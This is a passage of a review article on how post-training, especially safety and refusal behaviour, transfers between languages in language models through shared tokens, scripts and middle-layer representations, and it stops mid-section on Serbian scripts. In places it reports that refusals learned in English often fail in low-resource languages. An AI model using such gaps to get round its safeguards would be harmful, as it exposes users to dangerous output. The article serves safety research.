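# Tokenization, Script and Shared Representations in the Transfer of Values Between Languages in Language Models

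## How training in one language can reach another

Large language models predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers first train them on an enormous collection of writing in many languages, most of it English. Post-training then uses a much smaller collection to teach them to answer questions helpfully, refuse dangerous requests and stay polite. This stage is also mostly in English, yet people use the models in Hindi, Arabic, Swahili and Serbian. Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a change learned from data in one language also appears in another. Without it, developers would have to repeat post-training in every language.

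Training in one language does affect a model's behaviour in others, but unevenly. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety behaviour learned in English does not transfer reliably. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with the same request in a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or few language tools, however many people speak it. Researchers can measure a model's values as any evaluative disposition that shows in its answers, including refusals, biases, stated opinions, tone and priorities. Predicting which of these will transfer to which language requires some idea of how the model represents them.

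### From text to vectors

Before text enters a model, a fixed program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words, characters or bytes that the model handles as single units. Each token has a number on a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 entries. Common words in well-represented languages tend to have their own entry, while the tokenizer breaks other words into several pieces.

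Serbs, for example, write their language in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets and can convert one into the other letter by letter. The word for water is *voda* in Latin script and *вода* in Cyrillic. Serbian readers see these as the same word, but the two spellings have no tokens in common. Even the *o* and *a*, which look alike in both alphabets, have different character codes, so the spellings do not share a single byte. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, reports that the two scripts share no tokens for Serbian in general in Google's Gemma models. *Вода* is also the Russian word for water, and *voda* is also the Czech one, so Serbian shares tokens with Russian when written in Cyrillic and with Czech when written in Latin script.

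For every token in the vocabulary the model stores a vector, a list of numbers learned in training (4,096 of them in the smallest Llama-2). This is the token's embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest Llama-2 and 80 in the largest, and each layer adds a correction to it. If h(i, j) stands for the vector at position i in the text after layer j, then

h(i, j) = h(i, j−1) + f_j( h(1, j−1), …, h(i, j−1) ),

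where f_j is the computation that layer j performs on this position and all earlier ones. The numbers at any given layer are the model's representation of the text at that point. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

A language model processes text in all languages through the same layers. Only the input and output embedding vectors are specific to particular tokens, and so, indirectly, to particular languages and scripts.

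### What post-training changes, and in which languages

The first and longest stage of training adjusts all these numbers so that the model predicts ordinary text well. Post-training adjusts them further with different material. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply examples of good responses and make such responses more probable. In preference training, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning shifts the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that early work on both methods used almost entirely English data.

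Neither method confines its effects to English. When developers train a model to decline a dangerous request in English, the update changes the embeddings of the tokens in that request. It also changes the layer weights, which the model uses for every other language too.

Developers have published little about safety training in languages other than English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) examined 24 top-ranked models with technical reports. Twenty of them offered wide multilingual support, but only five reported safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) in several languages. Academic safety research also focuses mostly on English. Among the safety papers they found at the main computational linguistics venues in 2024, 118 dealt only with English and 35 covered other languages. Half of the English-only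 papers in their sample did not name the language they studied.

Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found multilingual safety evaluation in the documents of four: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This count can't be compared directly with the earlier survey's five, because the audit counted evaluation while the survey counted training and red-teaming, and the sets of models differ. Both counts include only what developers disclose, and companies may do more than they publish.

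*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares models' safety scores on 670 English prompts with their scores on the full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both. This suggests either that transfer from English has become very good in frontier models or that some developers train in the other three languages directly, but we can't tell which from the scores. The other twelve models scored 0.03 lower on the full set on average, though Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53 and two DeepSeek models gained slightly. Because a quarter of the full set is the English prompts, the gap between English and the other languages is about a third wider than these differences. Gemini 2.5 Flash must have scored about 0.49 outside English.

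Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned five small models 220 times on mixtures of up to ten languages, using translations of the same mathematics and software-calling tasks so that only the languages varied. Training in almost any language improved results in all of them. Adding one other language to English also helped languages absent from the mixture, with median accuracy gains over English-only training of 3.4% for software calls and 1.6% for mathematics. Gains were limited for distant low-resource languages. The experiment tested skills, not values, but it shows that post-training in one language can change a model's performance in a language absent from the training data.

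### Three channels

The most obvious way for training in one language to affect another is through shared tokens. If training on Russian text changes the vector of *вода*, the change immediately applies to the same word in Serbian written in Cyrillic, but not in Serbian written in Latin letters. Such overlap is common. The token *an*, for example, occurs in English, French and German. If values transfer through shared tokens, transfer should increase with token overlap and disappear without it. Overlap could also do harm when a token means different things in different languages, as with *Gift*, which means "poison" in German. Earlier studies disagreed about whether overlap helps or hurts overall, partly because they did not control for token frequency or for how finely the tokenizer split words. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, found in a controlled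 test that overlap generally helps. However, a model's readiness to refuse dangerous requests is unlikely to be stored in the vector of any single word. Shared tokens more plausibly contribute by drawing the vectors of two languages into the same region early in training, so that later layers come to treat the two languages alike.

A shared script connects languages more loosely. *Berlin*, *internet* and *virus* look the same in dozens of languages that use the Latin alphabet, while Russian has *Берлин*, *интернет* and *вирус*. Much of a script's effect must come through shared tokens, because languages can hardly share tokens without sharing letters. If a shared script aids transfer, English training should carry over more to Turkish and Swahili, which are unrelated to English but use the Latin alphabet, than to Greek, which is related to English but has its own alphabet. Romanization, writing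 a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script, should also matter. Hindi speakers who type *pani* for पानी (water) should get answers closer to the English ones than those who type in Devanagari.

The remaining possibility is that transfer happens through the middle layers. *Voda* and *вода* enter the model as unrelated vectors, but the layers may turn both into nearly the same representation, which stands for water rather than a spelling. A change in how later layers respond to that representation would then apply in both alphabets, and in any language whose word for water is represented the same way. If so, transfer doesn't require shared tokens, but the model must have learned the second language well enough to map its text to the shared representations. Transfer should therefore be strong for major languages in any script and weak for languages with little training text. It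 could also fail at the output stage, if the model represents a request correctly but has learned to produce the right response only in English.

The three can operate together, and in closely related languages with the same alphabet they almost certainly do.

### Evidence for shared representations

The modern debate began with a suspicion that models work in English internally. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this with the logit lens on Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English. The logit lens applies the unembedding to a vector from a middle layer as though it had come from the last one. This produces a ranking of tokens that roughly shows what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

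Wendler and colleagues gave the model four French words with Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as *fleur*, to translate. The last layer correctly ranked 花 first, but in the middle layers the top token was the English word *flower*. Over many such prompts, neither the Chinese nor the English word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The researchers concluded that the middle layers work in an abstract "concept space" that lies closer to English tokens than to others, which is a more cautious claim than that the model translates into English and back.

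In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model maps inputs with similar meanings to nearby points in a space shared across languages, and that its dominant training language only provides a way to interpret that space. They compared the directions of the vectors for 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. Translations were more alike than mismatched sentences, especially in the middle layers. When they ran Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, on English text, the logit lens showed Chinese in the middle layers. BLOOM, whose training mixture was fairly balanced, showed no clear intermediate language, but its vectors for translations were still close together. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on several language mixtures and found the same shared structure even in those trained without English, with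 language-specific decoding appearing only in the late layers. "Latent English" therefore looks like a by-product of training on English text.

Closeness alone does not prove that a model uses the shared space, so Wu and colleagues intervened in it. They took the difference between the vectors for *Good* and *Bad* in English and added it to Llama-3's activations while the model continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This shifted the sentiment of the continuations as intended, about as well as using *Bueno* and *Malo* or the Chinese equivalents did, and the text stayed roughly as fluent. This is the evidence for a shared space that bears most closely on values, because the intervention carried an evaluation from one language to another.

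Researchers can get a finer-grained picture with a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Because only a few patterns are active at a time, each tends to respond to one concept or property. Researchers call these patterns features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a closely related tool, with 30 million features, that imitates the computation in a model's layers. The paper traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

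The three computations followed the same steps. Features for smallness and for opposites became active and led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and selected *large*, *grand* or 大. Of the 27 features in the parts that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, although only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams. When the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and inserted features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. This swap required several times the normal activation. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. They could also change the language of the answer without changing its meaning.

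To test whether this example was typical, they compared whole paragraphs with their translations using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. Suppose a sentence with *voda* activates features 2, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and the same sentence in Cyrillic activates 2, 5, 9 and 14. They share three features out of six, so the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. Unrelated sentences share some features too, so the figure needs a baseline. Karne, who applied the measure to Serbian, found far more overlap between the two spellings of a sentence than between unrelated sentences. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the overlap between translations was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly language-specific. A smaller model showed less overlap, and the difference was largest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese,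 the pairs without a common script. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the larger model shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller one.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and it leaves out how the model directs attention between words, which mattered in this example. They also found that English remains privileged, since the multilingual features for largeness push more strongly towards the English word than towards its counterparts in other languages. If the same holds for refusals, a habit learned in English could be partly tied to English output even where all languages share the underlying concept. Anthropic takes the result to suggest that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. This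 is plausible, but the experiment traced a finished model and did not test whether the effects of training in one language spread to others.

### Beliefs, biases and safety behaviour

Beliefs, biases and safety behaviour may not all spread between languages in the same way. A language model's belief is a claim that its answers consistently affirm. A bias is a slant in how its answers treat a group or topic. Safety behaviour is how the model responds to requests that could lead to harm.

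Benchmark leaks provide some accidental evidence that beliefs transfer between languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite work showing that models whose training data included the English version of a test also score too high on its translations, because they reuse the answers they learned in English.

The survey by Yong and colleagues reports that training against toxic language and bias in one language tends to work in others, while refusal training does not. They leave the difference unexplained, as a puzzle for interpretability research. One possible reason is that a bias consists of associations between concepts, which a shared space would hold only once. Refusal may transfer less well because the model must recognise a request as dangerous and then switch to a different kind of answer, and either step can fail. Lemofouet and colleagues list uneven pre-training coverage, a lack of preference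 data from native speakers and poor transfer of safety representations among the causes, though the last is closer to a restatement of the problem.

Some harms have no English counterpart to transfer from. Yong and colleagues point out that in South-East Asia, "banana" can be an insult to people of Asian descent who are accused of adopting Western values. A model could miss this insult even if its languages perfectly shared representations of everything in its English safety data.

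### Confounders

Apart from tokens and scripts, the largest difference between languages is the amount of training data. German made up 0.17% of Llama-2's training text and Chinese 0.13%, which still came to 3.4 billion and 2.6 billion tokens, and most languages had far less. Developers seldom publish such figures, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates them by having open models generate random text and counting the languages in it. The estimates put the share of English much higher in the models' training data than in CommonCrawl, a large public archive of web pages. If a value learned in English appears in Spanish but not in Telugu, the reason may therefore be Telugu's script or the small amount of Telugu in the training data. Studies also define "low-resource" differently. Some apply it to languages with less than 0.1% of CommonCrawl, which includes Swahili,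 while *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) places Swahili in a middle tier because more datasets exist for it than for Hausa.

Kinship is harder to control for, because related languages often share an alphabet and much of their vocabulary. Russian and Serbian, for example, both inherited the word *вода*. Earlier work that Dhaliwal and colleagues cite uses grammatical similarity, shared vocabulary and dataset size to predict how well one language will help another, but these factors are usually correlated. The useful cases are languages that separate some of these influences. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet but is unrelated to English, Bengali is a distant relative of English written in a different script, and Serbian has two alphabets, so its script can change while kinship and meaning stay the same.

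Poor translation can also distort safety results by turning a dangerous request into a harmless or meaningless one, so that the model's answer is wrongly counted as a safety failure or success. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that 56% of the language versions in 242 multilingual test sets are translations from English. Onuoha and colleagues describe a project that put Hausa and Swahili material through identical steps, after which only the Swahili met the project's own quality threshold. They also cite a 2026 study in which translation quality was the main explanation for the remaining differences between languages in how often harmful requests got through. They found no test material on self-harm or sexual content by native writers in Hausa or Swahili, so there is no native benchmark for checking a gap between English and Hausa in those areas.

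## Bilingual models trained with and without shared tokens

Researchers train their own small bilingual models and vary only how many tokens the two languages share, to separate the effect of shared tokens from the effects of script and how closely the languages are related. Experiments from 2019 and 2020 suggested that sharing tokens made little difference to transfer. In 2025, Kallini and colleagues found almost no transfer without shared tokens.

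### The dispute over multilingual BERT

The early work was on multilingual BERT, or mBERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. BERT is an encoder, a model that reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in blanks. The training data did not mark any sentence as a translation of another. Yet when researchers fine-tuned mBERT on a task in one language, it could also do the task in others.

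The tasks were modest, such as picking out names or labeling parts of speech. In the inference task, the model sees two sentences and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing is right about 33% of the time. Later experiments added question answering and grammatical agreement. None of the tasks measured refusals, biases or opinions, and values may not transfer between languages in the way skills do.

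*How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) compared mBERT with a BERT trained only on English. Each model was fine-tuned to find names in one language and tested on another, using 16 languages. The English model scored lower when the names in the two languages shared fewer tokens, and near zero when the scripts differed. mBERT's score hardly depended on overlap, staying between 40% and 70% even for pairs with almost none. After fine-tuning on Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, mBERT labelled parts of speech in Hindi, which uses Devanagari, with 91% accuracy. From English to Japanese, its accuracy was only 49%, possibly because their word orders differ.

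Pires and colleagues still thought shared tokens helped create the common space. Numbers and web addresses look the same in every language, so the model has to give them a single representation. This could pull together the words that occur near them, then the neighbours of those words, until whole languages lie close to each other. In *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, Wu and Dredze (2019) tested mBERT on five tasks covering 39 languages in total and also reported that sharing parts of words helps transfer.

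Both papers examined only a finished model, whereas K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, changed the training data. They added a large constant to the code of every character in English Wikipedia, which produced a "Fake-English" that kept the grammar and word frequencies of English but shared no characters with any other language. They then trained small bilingual BERTs on Spanish, Hindi or Russian together with either real or fake English, and fine-tuned them for natural language inference on the English side. Accuracy in Spanish was 72.3% with real English and 70.9% with fake, and the loss was 0.5 points in Hindi and 0.7 in Russian. Scrambling the word order of the pretraining text lowered accuracy far more, from 59.6% to as little as 43.1% for transfer from Fake-English to Hindi.

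Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, reached a similar result with a different method. They attached a language label to every token, so that *Paris* in English and *Paris* in French became separate vocabulary entries. Average inference accuracy in French, Russian and Chinese fell by only 1.1 points. It fell by 22.6 points when each language had its own copy of the lower six of the model's eight layers, so they concluded that shared layers matter most. They also created extra shared tokens by replacing some words with dictionary translations. This raised accuracy by nearly four points in Chinese and by less than one in French, an early hint that distant languages gain most from tokens with a shared meaning.

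Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, used artificial languages with no token overlap and found that transfer was about as good as training in the second language, as long as the word order stayed the same. Philippy, Guo and Haddadan (2023), in *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, listed three studies that linked token overlap to better transfer and four that did not. They put Pires and colleagues in the second group, although Pires and colleagues write in their introduction that high overlap improves transfer.

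### Making a shared token separate

Kallini and colleagues studied the same question with decoders, models that predict the next token, as today's chatbots do. They paired English with Spanish, German, Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, and trained four models per pair, for a total of 24. Each model had 85 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), not counting its embeddings, which is about the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019. Each processed 6.6 billion tokens during training. The training text was translated sentence pairs from the web, shuffled together, so both languages covered the same content in roughly equal amounts.

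The researchers separated shared tokens by changing their numbers in the Spanish text. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens: 0 is *actor*, 1 is *pie*, 2 is *the* and 3 is *el*. *Actor* means the same in English and Spanish, while *pie* is Spanish for "foot". The model would normally receive *el actor* as 3, 0 and *el pie* as 3, 1. Adding the vocabulary size, 4, to every Spanish number turns these into 7, 4 and 7, 5, while the English *the actor* remains 2, 0. The model receives only the numbers, so tokens 0 and 4 begin training as unrelated as *voda* and *вода*, even though a person would read both tokens as *actor*.

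In general, if the vocabulary has N tokens and O′ is the set that the experimenter wants to share, a token x in the second language becomes

x′ = x if x is in O′, and x′ = x + N otherwise.

English tokens keep their numbers. If only *actor* were shared, *el actor* would become 7, 0 and *el pie* would become 7, 5. Unlike changing the letters, this method doesn't affect how the tokenizer splits each word or how often each token appears within its own language.

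The researchers trained models on each language pair in four settings, where the two languages shared all the tokens they had in common, only those with similar meanings, only those with different meanings, or none. To sort tokens by meaning, they collected 100 uses of each in both languages and ran them through XLM-R, a multilingual encoder. They averaged the vectors for each language, ranked the tokens by how similar the two averages were, and split the ranking in half. Even English and Chinese had 57,102 tokens in common, mostly because web text in either language contains some of the other.

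The researchers then fine-tuned all the models for inference in English only and tested them in the second language. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Second language | All common tokens shared | Similar meanings only | Different meanings only | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.59 | 73.99 | 74.55 | 42.67 |
| German | 69.44 | 69.98 | 69.30 | 35.01 |
| Turkish | 49.46 | 56.11 | 52.32 | 37.82 |
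| Chinese | 63.29 | 60.42 | 55.87 | 36.35 |
| Arabic | 61.32 | 61.14 | 49.40 | 32.93 |
| Swahili | 48.24 | 49.26 | 43.49 | 33.75 |

Without shared tokens, accuracy in Spanish fell from 74.59% to 42.67%, and in Arabic from 61.32% to 32.93%, which is no better than guessing. All 24 models scored between about 75% and 79% in English, so those without shared tokens had learned the task but largely could not apply it in the other language. In question answering, the Spanish score, which measures how far an answer's words match the correct ones, also fell, from 52.84 to 7.45. The models without shared tokens had more parameters, because they needed more embeddings, although each embedding got less training.

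Spanish and German did about equally well on inference whether they shared the half of the tokens with similar meanings or the half with different meanings. Meaning mattered much more in Arabic and Chinese. Tokens with similar meanings made up only about 10% of the Arabic test text, yet sharing them alone produced 28.2 of the 28.4 points gained with full overlap, which covered 61% of the text. In Chinese, tokens with similar meanings made up 8% of the text, and sharing them produced 24.1 of the 26.9 points. Tokens with different meanings were more than twice as common in the Chinese text, but sharing them produced only 19.5 points. In Arabic question answering, sharing tokens with different meanings raised the score only from 6.14 to 9.46, while sharing those with similar meanings raised it to 28.96.

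Kallini and colleagues point out that many of these effective tokens are English words that writers of Arabic and Chinese use in their sentences. In a Chinese review that mentions *Windows*, for example, Chinese characters surround a token that the model also sees in English sentences about computers. To predict the text, the model has to relate those characters to that token, which it can do most easily by treating the Chinese and English contexts alike. A token like *pie* doesn't help in this way because it appears in largely unrelated contexts in Spanish and English. Between closely related languages, the lack of such help may not matter much, since similar word order and sentence structure offer other clues.

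A common alphabet may not be enough for good transfer. In the table, English training carried over less well to Turkish and Swahili, which use Latin letters, than to Chinese and Arabic. Part of the reason may be a shortage of text. There were so few Swahili sentences that the model went through them almost 29 times, compared with about twice for Chinese and Arabic. Sharing tokens always beat sharing none in this experiment, but Turkish was the only language where sharing all of them was clearly worse than sharing only those with similar meanings, by 6.7 points.

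### Words that look alike and mean different things

Kallini and colleagues took the 500 tokens most similar in meaning and the 500 least similar from each language pair, and compared their English and foreign vectors in a middle layer of the models. In a model that represents meaning well, the vectors should be closer together for the first group. This was true of models with full overlap and also of models without any shared tokens. In the latter, the gap between the groups was 0.5 to 1 standard deviations, so some common structure forms without overlap, although it was evidently too weak for the inference task to transfer between languages.

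When the languages shared only tokens with different meanings, the order reversed in the four pairs with the most distant languages. In Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, words with different meanings had more similar vectors than words with the same meaning, by 1 to 1.6 standard deviations. They were similar only because they had the same token number. A shared token enters the first layer with the same embedding in both languages, and the layers have to use the surrounding words to distinguish its two meanings. In Spanish and German the layers cancelled the effect, leaving no difference between the two groups of words, but there were fewer clues in the distant languages.

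If a shared token can bring the wrong meaning with it, it might also bring the wrong associations. Kallini and colleagues did not test this, so what follows is inference. The Turkish for "day" is *gün*, which people often type without the dots, as *gun*. A model trained on a lot of English and little Turkish might carry over some of the English word's link with violence and treat a harmless Turkish sentence as suspect. The risk would be greatest in distant languages with little training text. The effect may well be small, though, because the distortion was in the vectors of single tokens, and the same models still did better at inference tasks than those without overlap. A large model also has far more training in telling meanings apart by context.

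*Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues, 2026) suggests that tokens shared between Dutch and English can help even when their meanings conflict. The researchers listed 2,806 "friends" such as *winter*, which mean the same in both languages, and 511 "false friends" such as *brand*, which is Dutch for "fire". They trained four small decoders on 300 million Dutch tokens and 100 million English ones. One model shared embeddings between the languages for both groups of words, one for friends only, one for false friends only, and one for neither. All four shared embeddings for punctuation and names.

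They then measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word, using sentences from experiments on how bilingual people read. One pair was "The residents dislike the *winter*" and the same sentence with *prison*, a word that exists only in English. Bilingual readers read friends faster than comparable words, and find false friends harder or no different. In the models, surprisal was lower for both kinds than for the comparison words when the languages shared their embeddings, but for neither kind when they did not. Only the model that shared embeddings just for friends reproduced the pattern seen in bilingual readers.

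The likely reason is that a shared embedding is trained on both languages, so the model has in effect seen the word more often. For false friends, the word's frequency in English helped to explain how well the model predicted it in Dutch. For friends, the frequencies in the two languages were too closely related to separate their effects. This differs from the Arabic and Chinese results, where meaning mattered a great deal, but the measurements differ too. Predicting a word is easier when its embedding is well trained, whatever the word means, whereas applying an English skill to a Dutch sentence requires the model to represent the two languages in similar ways. Dutch is also as close to English as German is, and in German the meaning of the shared tokens hardly affected inference either. The evidence is thin, with only 22 test sentences for friends and 32 for false friends.

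### Passing on a rule of grammar

*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tests for a more abstract kind of transfer, in which a model learns a grammatical rule in one language and uses it in the next. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees with *dogs*. A learner that had seen only simple sentences might conclude that verbs agree with the nearest noun and write *plays*. Sentences with another noun between the subject and the verb reveal the correct rule.

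The researchers first trained small decoders on English, German, Russian or Japanese, with or without such revealing sentences, and then trained them all on English text that had none. Any advantage from the revealing sentences therefore had to come from the first stage. On artificial test sentences where guessing scores 50%, the advantage was 5.5 points when the first language was also English, 1.7 for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese.

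They then applied the renumbering of Kallini and colleagues. When English followed English but all the tokens had new numbers, the advantage shrank from 5.5 points to 0.8. The model used little of what it had learned, even though the grammar, words and spelling were the same. Sharing just 1,000 tokens restored the advantage to 5.8 points, although it took longer to appear in training. For German, sharing 1,000 tokens gave an advantage of 2.7 points, compared with 0.8 when no tokens were shared.

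This bears more directly on values than the Dutch experiment, because a rule about which noun a verb agrees with is not specific to any one word. It suggests that a disposition stored in the layers can also depend on shared tokens to transfer to a new language. But the effects were small, and on sentences from real text, only the transfer from English to English was statistically convincing. Yamaguchi and colleagues also froze the layers during the second stage, so only the embeddings could change. They caution that the results may not hold in ordinary multilingual training, where the layers also change and the model learns the languages at the same time.

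### Why the encoders needed so little overlap

Scores fell by only about a point when K and colleagues removed every shared character, but by 12 to 34 points in newer experiments where Kallini and colleagues removed every shared token. A likely explanation for the difference is that K and colleagues' encoders had other connections between the languages.

In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) looked for these connections in tiny BERTs trained on the English New Testament and a renumbered copy of it. They identified three. BERT adds a vector for each position in a text, so the fifth word gets the same position vector in both languages. It uses the same special tokens in both, such as the one that marks a blank. And during training it sometimes replaces a word with a random one from the vocabulary, which can put a foreign word in the middle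 of an English sentence. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well its vectors matched words and sentences with their translations. The original model scored 0.70. With separate position vectors for each language, it scored 0.30. With all three connections removed, it scored 0.12, though it could still fill in blanks almost as well.

The decoders that Kallini and colleagues trained had fewer of these connections. Decoder training has no blanks to fill and no random replacements. These decoders also handled position by rotating vectors inside the layers, as many large models now do, instead of adding the same vector to words in both languages. Removing the shared tokens may therefore have removed the last strong connection, while several remained in the BERT experiments. The results of Wu, Conneau and colleagues support this explanation. When they separated the positions and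 the output layer as well as the tokens, and stopped inserting random foreign words, the loss grew from 1.1 points to 4.5. The decoders still lost much more, so something else must differ too. A direct test would be to train encoders and decoders on the same text with the same renumbering.

The balance between the languages may also matter. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained decoders of the same size on two copies of English with separate tokens. When each copy supplied half the text, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, so lower is better) was 26.1. A model trained on only one copy, with half as much text, reached 25.3, so adding the second copy made the model slightly worse at the first.

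When the text was split 90% to 10% instead of evenly, perplexity on the rarer copy was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained on that small amount of text alone. The improvement was equivalent to training on twice as much of that text. The embeddings of matching words, which had been unrelated in the balanced model, now pointed in somewhat similar directions. Models fine-tuned on the common copy also did better on the rare one. With ten copies, one of which supplied half the text, each rare copy gained as much as it would have from 3.6 times the data. Larger models benefited more from imbalance.

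Kallini and colleagues used about equal amounts of two languages, which on this evidence is close to the worst case for a model without shared tokens. Balance can't explain all of the difference from the BERT experiments, because K and colleagues also used equal amounts of English, Spanish and Russian. Commercial models, by contrast, are much larger, cover dozens of languages and learn mostly from English, all of which should favour shared representations inside the layers. Schäfer and colleagues could not establish that imbalance has the same effect in real languages, so this remains a reasonable guess.

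No language in a commercial model has a vocabulary entirely its own. Even Serbian written in Cyrillic shares tokens with Russian, and texts in every language contain numbers and web addresses. If 1,000 shared tokens are enough to transfer a grammatical rule between languages in a small model, indirect links like these may be enough to align the representations of two scripts in a large one. Shared tokens would then matter more while the model is learning a common representation space than when it later uses that space.

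### Measuring and removing the gap between scripts

If so, counting identical tokens is a poor way to predict transfer between scripts. Hindi and Urdu are closely related, and models transfer skills between them easily, but the two languages have few tokens in common. Hämmerl, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Literal Token Overlap*, proposed measuring token alignability instead. They used a statistical program to match the tokens in sentences with the tokens in their translations. If one token for "water" regularly appears opposite one token in the translation, the program can pair them with confidence, even if they look nothing alike. If the tokenizer splits one of the words into fragments that also occur in many other words, the pairing becomes uncertain.

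They compared alignability with an older measure, based on how often identical tokens occur in each language, in a set of small encoders. For labelling parts of speech across different scripts, with one common kind of tokenizer, the older measure had a correlation with transfer of only 0.08, against 0.46 for alignability. For finding names, the correlations were 0.30 for the older measure and 0.52 for alignability. Within a single script, the older measure did as well or better. It also predicted transfer better for inference across scripts, at 0.40 against 0.29, but those models were poor at inference and their results mostly followed the amount of training text.

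Alignability only correlates with transfer, and it reflects both the quality of the tokenizer and the similarity of the languages, since related languages are easier to align with any tokenizer. Hämmerl and colleagues compared how similarly three larger decoders represented sentences and their translations. Alignability predicted this similarity better than literal overlap did for Mistral, but worse for Llama 3 and Aya 23.

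Another approach is to remove the difference in script before training. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained 16 encoders on four groups of eight languages, with each group's text written in four ways: normal spelling, phonetic symbols, Latin letters, and Latin letters scrambled by a different cipher for each language. The ciphers kept the common alphabet but destroyed any resemblance between related words. The models were then fine-tuned in each target language, including many absent from the pretraining text. This tests how well a model adapts to a new language, rather than how well it transfers a skill from English without further training.

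Romanized text gave the best results in seven of eight evaluation settings. For new languages in the group with the most varied languages and scripts, inference accuracy was 54.9% with normal spelling, 63.6% with romanization and 62.9% with the cipher. Most of the gain therefore came from using letters already in the model's vocabulary rather than from recognisable words. With normal spelling, the tokenizer had no entries for scripts missing from its training data and replaced much of the text with a symbol for "unknown". The cipher was less effective for finding names, where romanization had a clearer advantage.

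Languages that shared longer tokens with the pretraining text also tended to do better, while those that shared many single letters tended to do worse. A single letter means little by itself, but a sequence of six is often part of a name or a borrowed word. This fits the finding that tokens with a common meaning account for most of the benefit in Arabic and Chinese. These are correlations across languages and writing methods, so they can't show that the longer tokens caused the improvement.

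Current large models would probably gain less from romanization than these encoders did. Many of their tokenizers break an unfamiliar character into bytes instead of marking it as unknown, which removes the biggest obstacle. Most have also learned each language mainly in its usual script, so converting text to Latin letters after training can make them less accurate. When Pires and colleagues tested mBERT on sentences that mixed Hindi and English, it labelled 87% of the words correctly when the Hindi was in Devanagari and 50% when it was in Latin letters.

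## One language in two alphabets

Renumbering tokens gives a model two artificial versions of the same language. Serbian, which has two alphabets, is close to a natural case, as is Hindi, which people write in Devanagari but also type in Latin letters. When researchers compare a model's internal representations of the two forms of a sentence, any difference must come from how the sentence is written.

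Two studies made this comparison in spring 2026, and their conclusions look incompatible. One found that models represent the two forms in largely the same way, and the other found that models represent them almost entirely separately.

### Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic

Karne put together 30 sets of three short sentences (an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence), translated them into Cyrillic Serbian with Google Translate, and converted the result letter by letter into the Latin alphabet. Karne then ran the sentences through five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and used sparse autoencoders with 65,536 features to list the features active at the last token of each sentence. A decoder reads from left to right, so it has processed the whole sentence only at that token.

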